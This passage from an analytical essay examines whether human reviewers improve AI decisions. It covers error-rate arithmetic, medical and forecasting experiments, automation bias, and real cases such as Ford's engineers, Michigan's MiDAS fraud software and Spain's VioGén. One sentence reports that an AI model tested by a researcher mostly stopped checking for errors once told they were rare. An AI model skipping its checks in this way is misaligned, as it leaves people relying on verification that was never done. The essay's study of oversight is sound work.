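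Sometimes one person uses the AI and someone else has to correct the output, yet the first person's performance figures may still improve. Niederhoffer and colleagues, in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), surveyed 1,150 American employees and found that 40% had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked finished but wasn't good enough to use. Those recipients estimated that they spent almost two hours dealing with each instance.

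Employers may not allow for this work in people's schedules or pay. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that hospitals often increase the risk of burnout when they introduce AI without redesigning jobs around it. TechRadar's *New report on AI adoption warns workers could face more complex responsibilities* describes an article in *Occupational Medicine* that warns of "hidden workloads". Staff may take on more responsibility without a pay rise because AI is supposed to have made their jobs easier.

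Cleaning up after an AI is a weaker argument for people's lasting value than the clerk's phone call, because using the AI creates that work and a better system should create less of it.

### What Ford did

In June 2026, Ford seemed to provide evidence for the value of experienced staff. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. He said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

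*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some former employees and others from suppliers. Ford said that the number was more than 350 and that they came "through internal promotions or new talent" (Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). They train younger engineers, help reprogram the AI tools and hold compulsory weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before production. In the same month, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's ranking of initial quality, up from tenth in 2025.

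Ford added the 350 engineers over three years, and they included internal promotions and new hires as well as former employees. Many accounts simplified this. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, whose summary is AI-generated, describes Ford replacing experienced engineers with AI and then rehiring 350 of them. It also lists a headline claiming that Ford "fired its best engineers" and later brought them back. Poon said that experienced workers had left before Ford captured what they knew, but was vague about why they left.

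Ford also kept its AI. One system uses more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alerts a worker when it finds a problem.

We can't tell how much the engineers contributed to the better ranking, because Ford changed many other things. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Ford also created a 40-person software quality team and more than 100,000 automated tests. To separate these effects, Ford could have assigned the engineers to some vehicle programmes earlier than others and compared the results.

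The ranking also counts only problems that owners report in the first 90 days, and a company's position depends partly on how its rivals do. Ford was still issuing more recalls than any other American carmaker, with 51 from January to late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. It had been adding engineers for about two years when it came tenth and set a record for recalls. That doesn't rule out a delayed benefit, since cars take years to design and many recalls involve older models.

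Ford's managers evidently came to believe that their AI needed experienced engineers' knowledge. But much of what these engineers do is now recorded, because mentoring and weekly reviews are part of their jobs.

### When helping does harm

Fixing a problem can hide its cause. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals. When equipment or supplies were missing, the nurses usually worked around the problem and carried on. When one nurse's ward ran out of clean linen, she took some from another ward for her patients. The other ward then had less linen, and nobody had found out why hers had run out. The nurses seldom told anyone who could have dealt with the cause, partly because they were too busy.

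The clerk's phone call has the same weakness. It corrected one claim, but the form will mislead other people about how much they can list until somebody changes it. Managers who see only the good result have no reason to change it.

Unrecorded help can also be unfair. In *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), White, Nathan and Faller emailed American election officials with questions about voting, and varied whether the sender's name suggested a white or a Latino voter. Officials replied less often to senders with Latino names, and gave them less helpful answers. A clerk with time for a few extra calls a day may help the claimants who seem most familiar or sympathetic, and the office wouldn't notice if it kept no record of the calls. Software that treats every form alike would at least avoid this kind of unfairness.

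Neither objection shows that organisations would be better off without the help. The linen case is a reason to make it easy to report a fault after working round it, and the emails are a reason to check who gets the help.

### Writing it down

*A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the collection containing Star and Strauss's article, warns that revealing work can have drawbacks as well as benefits, so it isn't obvious that organisations should record more of this unwritten work.

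Staff have good reason to keep their methods to themselves if they expect their employer to treat greater efficiency as a reason to employ fewer people. In the early 1990s, a Xerox district manager in Colorado gave technicians two-way radios so that they could talk while working alone, and agreed that managers would not listen in. The technicians used the radios to diagnose faults, find parts and train new colleagues. Headquarters then reasoned that if radios made technicians more efficient, Xerox could employ fewer of them.

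Some records are less threatening. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year studying cancer specialists who used AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers added a log that showed who had done what to a treatment plan, when and why, so that colleagues could follow the reasoning. Managers could not see the log, clinicians could hide their names, and it was separate from the performance figures. The clinicians considered this "safe enough". The same protections would make it harder for managers to check whether staff were using their discretion fairly.

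Records can also help software learn the work. In 1991, Xerox's researchers showed technicians an early version of this, an AI system for diagnosing faults, and the technicians replied that it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. Today's AI could do much more with a database like Eureka. A language model could also flag that a burst pipe in a ground-floor flat should have damaged more than one carpet, and an AI agent could phone the claimant to check.

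This weakens the case for keeping people to spot odd cases, at least when the oddity is visible in the file. It has less effect on the case for keeping people to find new faults. Two technicians had to work out the dicorotron problem before anyone could write a tip about it, although an AI system that handled repairs might eventually find and record such faults itself. People can also object to improper instructions. An AI can refuse them too, but its owner may be able to retrain it or switch to a more obedient one without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

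### How to measure its value

Nobody has shown that people contribute *most* through unrecorded work. Orr and others who watched people closely found a lot of unrecorded work, but they didn't measure what share of the results depended on it. The Eureka trial measured the value of shared tips, and only over two months.

An insurer with many offices could run a better test. It would give every office the same AI and the same number of staff, then randomly assign each office to one of three groups. In the first group, reviewers would only approve or change the AI's proposals. In the second, they would also have time and permission to phone claimants, help colleagues and get faulty forms changed. In the third, an AI agent would make the phone calls, which would show whether this work needs a person.

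The insurer couldn't judge the results from its own files, because the payment for one carpet looks correct there. Independent assessors would have to contact a random sample of claimants and find out what they had really lost, without knowing which kind of office had handled the claim. They should look for overpayments as well as underpayments, and compare how different groups of claimants fared. The insurer should also count complaints, repeat calls and faults that staff got permanently fixed.

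The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong in the way the burst-pipe payment was, and giving reviewers time to phone would halve this to 1%. The assessors would need to investigate about 2,300 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if results varied a lot between offices.

Before the trial, observers should spend some weeks with the clerks. Otherwise the researchers would measure only the kinds of unrecorded work they had already thought of. The trial should also run for at least two years, since a shorter one could miss what happens to new clerks when nobody has time to teach them.

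## Can reviewers tell when the AI is wrong?

Organisations usually employ reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, though a clerk can also do a lot of good by phoning a claimant. Defenders and critics of human review disagree about how well people can catch these mistakes.

In experiments, reviewers catch some of an AI's errors, often fewer than half, and also wrongly overturn some of its correct decisions. So whether they help overall depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

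### When review does more harm than good

Call the AI's error rate *e*, the reviewers' correction rate *d* and their wrong-override rate *f*. The final error rate adds the errors that reviewers miss to the ones they introduce:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if the reviewers make more corrections than wrong overrides, which means that *e·d* must be greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*.

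Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 claims a day, and its reviewers correct half of the AI's errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct proposals. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 100 errors a day. The reviewers correct 50 of these and introduce 18 new ones, so the office sends out 68 wrong decisions, or 6.8%. The office then buys a better AI that is wrong only 2% of the time. The reviewers now correct 10 of its 20 errors but introduce almost 20 new ones, so the final error rate is 2.96%. Although the reviewers work in the same way as before, they now increase the number of errors by almost half, when they used to reduce it by about a third.

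If the AI's error rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% for these reviewers, the office would make fewer mistakes without them.

This calculation counts every error equally, which an insurer may not want to do. A reviewer might approve a fire claim that the AI wrongly refused, then overpay someone for spoiled food. Even with the better AI, reviewers are worth having if the errors they correct are on average about twice as costly as the ones they introduce. The calculation also assumes that reviewers behave the same way however good the AI is, which is probably untrue.

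### Conditions for synergy

The inequality compares review with the AI alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the person and the AI together must also do better than the person alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically when synergy occurs. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which a person forms a view, sees the AI's answer and then decides. The person's first view, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight "reliance patterns". The last column shows how often each occurred when radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans.

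| Person's first view | AI's answer | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
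| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |

People rarely abandon an answer that the AI shares. If they never do, only disagreements matter, and Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- when the person overrules the AI, the person is right more than half the time ("human correction");
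- when the person gives way to the AI, the AI is right more than half the time ("algorithmic correction").

If the AI is more accurate than the human, human correction is enough, because it implies the other condition. Human correction is also the same test as the inequality for review: reviewers must overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly. The radiologists failed this test, overruling the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

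A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still pass this test if they overrule the AI in the right cases, such as when Meehl's professor has broken his leg.

### Seven medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven datasets from doctors who worked with an AI system. We can also use their published counts to calculate the doctors' correction and wrong-override rates, and the turning point below which those rates would make the AI's results worse.

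| What the doctors assessed | AI's error rate | Correction rate | Wrong-override rate | Final error rate | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures | 22% | 86% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Bowel lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Knee injuries | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
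| Risk of bowel bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Heart rhythms | 30% | 29% | 17% | 34% | 38% |

In the studies of spinal fractures, colitis and bowel lesions, the doctors and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone. In all three, the doctors alone were one to four percentage points more accurate than the AI. In the other four studies, the AI alone was three to 11 points more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors made its results worse.

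Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is much better than its users, people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In the four studies without synergy, doctors who started with the right answer kept it at least 84% of the time when the AI disagreed. Their bigger problem was keeping wrong answers. When they started wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer between 59% and 84% of the time. In the bowel lesion study, where synergy did occur, doctors did this only 23% of the time.

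A simpler explanation for the trap is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, and the doctor is wrong in more of their disagreements. Doctors who overrule it as freely as before will then do harm, even if they haven't become lazy or deferential. These doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn than a reviewer who sees the AI's proposal first.

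The turning points are high. If an AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, doctors with these rates would make its results worse in all seven studies. This finding shouldn't be applied directly to insurance, where the evidence is often less ambiguous than a scan. There are also only seven studies, and five used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, on spinal fractures and bowel lesions, both found synergy.

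### Averages from hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides a much larger body of evidence. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, and AI agents do most of the work of finding papers and extracting their results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI.

These experiments measured performance in different units, such as test scores and minutes. To combine the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is ten marks on a test, a *g* of 0.5 means the two averages differ by five marks.

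People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53, or about five marks on that test. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with an average *g* of −0.35, or about three and a half marks. So AI usually helps a person, but an organisation that knew which was better at the task would, on average, have got better results by using only that one.

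The comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two scores is partly due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues also estimate that over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular office. The 171 results come from only 54 experiments, and when the researchers excluded eight experiments with unusual results, the average shrank to −0.20.

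Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The AI agents could have missed or misread papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked separate samples. That model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. The age of the AI systems studied is a bigger problem for anyone buying AI today. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiment, so many of the systems are probably out of date.

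The same researchers found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.23. The combination did worse than the better of the two on decisions but better on creating content, such as text. It beat both when the person was better than the AI and usually fell short when the AI was better, which matches the seven medical studies. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the 106 experiments used older AI, often simple systems that sorted cases into categories.

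### Assistance and review

Most experiments in these meta-analyses test assistance, in which a person does a task and can use the AI's help. In review, the AI has already done the task and the person decides whether to accept the result.

The 2026 analysis included only papers that compared people working with AI to people working alone. That comparison can help a lawyer decide whether to buy a writing tool. But an office whose AI already proposes every decision needs to know how the AI performs with and without reviewers, and most of the 420 papers never tested the AI alone.

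An average score also doesn't show whether a group did badly because its members rejected good advice or because they accepted bad advice. An office would deal with these problems in opposite ways, so it needs separate figures for the correction rate and the wrong-override rate.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists thought an AI system had suggested a category for each scan. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

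The last column, calculated from the other two, shows what the final error rate would have been if the hospital had used the radiologists' ratings for those 40 scans. The error rate for the suggestions alone was 30%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
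| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors, and they improved on the suggestions by only about one percentage point. The other two groups made the results worse. All three groups also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so too much trust in the AI was only part of the problem.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions were not from a real AI product. A hospital would be unlikely to use a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with no suggestion. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, though that is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%.

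Experience protected reviewers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On some scans without an aneurysm, the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings of this kind, so the finding that the AI had no effect on very experienced readers is tentative.

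### Experts who were warned

The radiologists had reason to trust the suggestions. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) instead told 12 people with teaching experience to verify the AI's output because it could be wrong. The participants first scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each. Without telling them, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

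The experts disagreed with the 26 planted errors 44% of the time, and with scores that were about right 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out, which is encouraging because large errors usually matter most. But if they had overridden every score they disagreed with, and every override of a planted error had put the score right, they would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

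The experts also had favourable conditions, because they had already scored every video themselves and the researchers kept only planted errors that someone could verify by watching the video. The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, but this doesn't mean they failed to act on the errors they noticed. An expert who gave a video a four and then saw the AI give it a one had good reason to keep the four.

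The AI also found that one video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake all 12 experts had missed. They were experts in teaching, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Reviewers can't be experts in everything an AI produces.

### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

If people can't catch most errors when they review every case, an organisation could ask them only about the cases where the AI is least confident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and spotting deception.

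On the main set of test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from several people. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method for choosing between them could have raised the AI's score by only about nine percentage points. Methods based on the AI's and the people's confidence raised it by at most 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

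Xu and colleagues then looked at 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. People without help got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%. When people could see the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, they got 38.3%. That is a large improvement, but it puts them ahead of the AI by less than one question in 122.

The improvement came mostly from copying the AI when it was right. On questions the AI answered correctly, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to favour the AI's first suggestion, even when its second was correct.

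The participants were ordinary people, and some of the questions covered graduate-level science, so specialists might have done much better. A newer model might also be better at judging when it is likely to be wrong. But the experiment shows that asking people about the AI's least certain answers doesn't help much if they don't know the answers either.

### What the reviewer knows

Knowledge may also explain some of the more hopeful results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew some facts that the model lacked. A person could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest without ever detecting a mistake in its reasoning. As models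 learn more, people will have fewer chances to do this.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people judged GPT-4's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In one, participants could research the answers online. Afterwards, they were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

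The question-answering experiments say little about broken-leg cases, because their participants usually had no private information about the questions.

### Adding a monitor to a forecast

Sele and Chugunova (2024) came closer to testing review itself in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 could adjust it. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

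The people who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, although they could have submitted each one with a click. Their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, slightly worse than the 17.4 for the group that couldn't make changes. They were also more confident in their predictions than that group was.

These monitors did not prevent the worst mistakes, though doing so might have made them worth having despite a slightly worse average. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were furthest from the truth, compared with 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the bad estimates they did adjust.

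This result is less surprising given that the participants had the same nine facts as the model. A very bad estimate probably meant that a pupil was unusual in some way those facts didn't show, so even a careful monitor couldn't have seen from the screen that this estimate was worse than the last one. Green's judges have the same difficulty, but a claims reviewer with an invoice to check often doesn't, so this experiment is a better guide to reviewing predictions than to reviewing records. The participants also had no relevant expertise and never found out how accurate they had been.

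### Why people miss rare errors

Errors were common in these experiments. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the trial set were wrong. A company would want an AI that makes far fewer mistakes, but people get worse at finding things as those things become rarer.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how often people miss rare targets in a visual search task. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer.

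One reason is that people have to decide when to stop searching. If half of the images contain a target, someone who hasn't found one has good reason to keep looking, but if 99 out of 100 contain nothing, giving up early is nearly always the right decision, so people learn to give up sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, because they know from experience that there probably isn't one.

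Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets were hasty responses. In their experiment, people who could go back and correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. An office could copy this by letting reviewers reopen a claim they have just approved. But haste can't be the whole explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare.

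People also tend to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a claims reviewer might be good at spotting duplicate invoices, which turn up every week, but miss an error the AI makes twice a year.

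Unlike someone searching an image, a reviewer reading a claim can work through it line by line, but they still have to decide how long to spend on it. The AI model that Lijo tested mostly stopped checking when he told it that errors were rare, because checking was no longer worth the time. A person with 200 claims to finish may reach the same conclusion without doing the calculation.

Suppose the claims office's new AI is wrong only 2% of the time and, because errors are rarer, reviewers correct 30% of them instead of the half they corrected with the old AI. If reviewers still wrongly change 2% of the AI's correct proposals, the final error rate is 3.36%, up from the 2.96% it would be if they still corrected half of the errors. But people who expect few errors may also override the AI less often. If reviewers wrongly change only 0.5% of correct proposals, the final error rate is 1.89%, slightly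 better than the AI alone. Whether review does harm therefore depends on how often reviewers wrongly override the AI as well as how many errors they miss.

### An experiment with current AI

None of these experiments measured trained reviewers' accuracy in checking a leading current model that is wrong only a few times in a hundred. Anthropic's test of permission requests used a recent coding agent, but didn't report how often reviewers wrongly overrode it.

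An insurer could fill this gap with a few thousand closed claims. Independent assessors would establish the right decision for each, using all the documents and contacting the claimant where necessary. A leading model would then propose a decision for each from the original file. The researchers should use the model's real errors, since errors invented by a person may be easier or harder to spot.

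The researchers could create sets of claims in which the AI is wrong 20%, 5% or 2% of the time by choosing how many of the wrong proposals to include. They would randomly assign experienced claims staff to one of these sets and tell them its error rate, as Lijo told his model. Another group would decide the same claims without AI. The results would show whether the AI with reviewers does better than both the AI alone and people alone, and how the correction and wrong-override rates change as errors become rarer.

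At each error rate, half of the reviewers should see only the file the AI saw. The others should also see later evidence, such as a letter from a hospital. This would separate noticing that the AI has misjudged the evidence from knowing something that the AI didn't. Most existing experiments can't distinguish between the two.

Measuring how often reviewers correct the AI would take a lot of work, which may be why researchers usually test people with far more errors than a good AI makes. To measure a correction rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 96 errors. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, each group would have to review 4,800 claims. Five reviewers would need just under five working days at 200 claims a day each, or 48 working days at 20 a day. The insurer should try both speeds, because the critics mostly describe rushed reviewers and the defenders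 mostly assume unhurried ones.

If unhurried reviewers who saw only the AI's file reduced its errors when its error rate was 2%, the critics would be wrong about what people can do. If only reviewers with the extra evidence reduced errors, an insurer would do better to collect that evidence from claimants than to have someone reread every file. It should also test whether the AI could use the evidence just as well. If neither group reduced errors, the insurer would need another reason to keep a person approving routine claims.

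## What reviewers do in real organisations

Most participants in these experiments saw only what the AI saw, and nobody suffered if they got an answer wrong. Reviewers at work may have years of experience, other records to consult and a family waiting for the decision, all of which could make them better at catching errors. But they may have less time and a manager who expects them to agree with the AI.

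### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence for human review is the exception Green cited, and it comes from a software fault. Call workers at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that uses county records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the likelihood that the authorities will place a child outside the home, or that someone will report the family again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

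Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it could miss a family's history with child services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the score each report should have had. They compared what workers did when the displayed score was right, too low or too high. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those. This left 11,802 reports.

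The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% when it was not. Of the reports they sent, the county later provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others. The workers had apparently picked out families who needed help.

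Reviewers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They declined to send the other 43% of the mislabelled reports, even though this required a supervisor's approval. At lower scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

The tool seems to have changed which families the workers chose to investigate. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The total share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

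The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this information and the workers' experience both helped, but they couldn't vary either one to test this. Workers who join later might do worse, as Bainbridge warned about the second generation of operators.

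We also can't calculate a correction rate from the study, because the recalculated score is only a better estimate of risk. A report with a true score of 15 may well deserve an investigation. Nobody investigated the reports that workers declined, so we don't know how many of those children needed help.

More importantly, the fault was in the data, so workers with the right records could notice a score that didn't match those records. That is little evidence of whether they could spot a bad prediction that the tool had made from good data.

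### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. When an employer's wage records didn't match someone's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days got a finding of fraud. So did anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated they hadn't meant to give false information. The penalty could be four times the amount they owed.

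MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. By the end of its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that went to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). People often give the first figure as 93%, but that comes from an early batch, in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017).

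Findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator took part, though this comparison is weaker evidence for human review than it looks. The state still wrongly accused people of fraud in about 9,900 cases that had gone to a member of staff.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. People who could explain themselves were probably less likely to end up with a false finding than people who never saw the questionnaire. The agency also reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The 22,589 cases therefore exclude anyone an investigator cleared, so we can't tell what share of the software's false accusations the investigators stopped.

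In most of the cases the agency counted as reversals, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, so a person should have contributed most in these cases.

The agency's rules left staff little room to disagree with the software. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't answer. A consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant" to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. The firm suggested requiring a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with the system.

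The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of the claim. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's averaging. Investigators who followed the agency's rule would have made this error however careful they were, so these reversals are better evidence about the agency's instructions than about its staff's attention.

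In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Staff could have caught some of these errors the first time if they had made the same effort.

The court records also raise doubts about what "staff involvement" meant. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But in the log, each stage of the decisions was marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. The steps took several seconds and ran between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

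### What an override rate can show

Few organisations have re-examined their decisions as Michigan did. More often, the only published figure is the override rate, the share of the AI's proposals that reviewers change. Staff at Poland's job centres changed just under one in 100 of the categories the algorithm assigned, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

A low rate could mean that the tool was good or that the staff weren't checking it. If we knew how often the tool was wrong, we could at least set a limit on how much good the staff did:

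correction rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI's error rate

Staff changed 1% of the Polish categories. If 10% of the categories were wrong, staff corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected all of them. They would have reached either maximum only if every change corrected an error.

Nobody outside the government could easily find out which was true. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note that restricted access to such algorithms makes it hard to assess their reliability. Jobseekers also couldn't appeal against their category (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022), so there were no successful appeals to count. The best evidence that the low rate was a bad sign is that the staff had too little time and feared their supervisors.

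When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer enters her answers to a set of questions into VioGén, a program that scores her risk of further abuse. Police check discreetly from time to time on women with the lowest scores and give an alarm button to those with the highest. Officers can raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

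About 8% of women VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and The New York Times found that 55 of those women had a negligible or low score.

The last figure is alarming, but it isn't an error rate, because it depends on how many of all the women assessed had these scores. If they made up 80% of the women assessed and 56% of those killed, their risk would be about a third of the other women's. The tool would then give the police useful information but still miss most of the women who died.

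It's also hard to tell whether officers improve on the scores, because a higher score brings more protection. If an officer rightly raises a woman's score and the protection works, the change will look unnecessary afterwards. Researchers therefore can't judge officers' changes just by checking whether women whose scores were raised suffered more violence than women whose scores were left alone. They would also need to know what the officer saw at the time. The research group Eticas says in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that it offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit several times, and that the ministry took no action. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

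### Judges and risk scores

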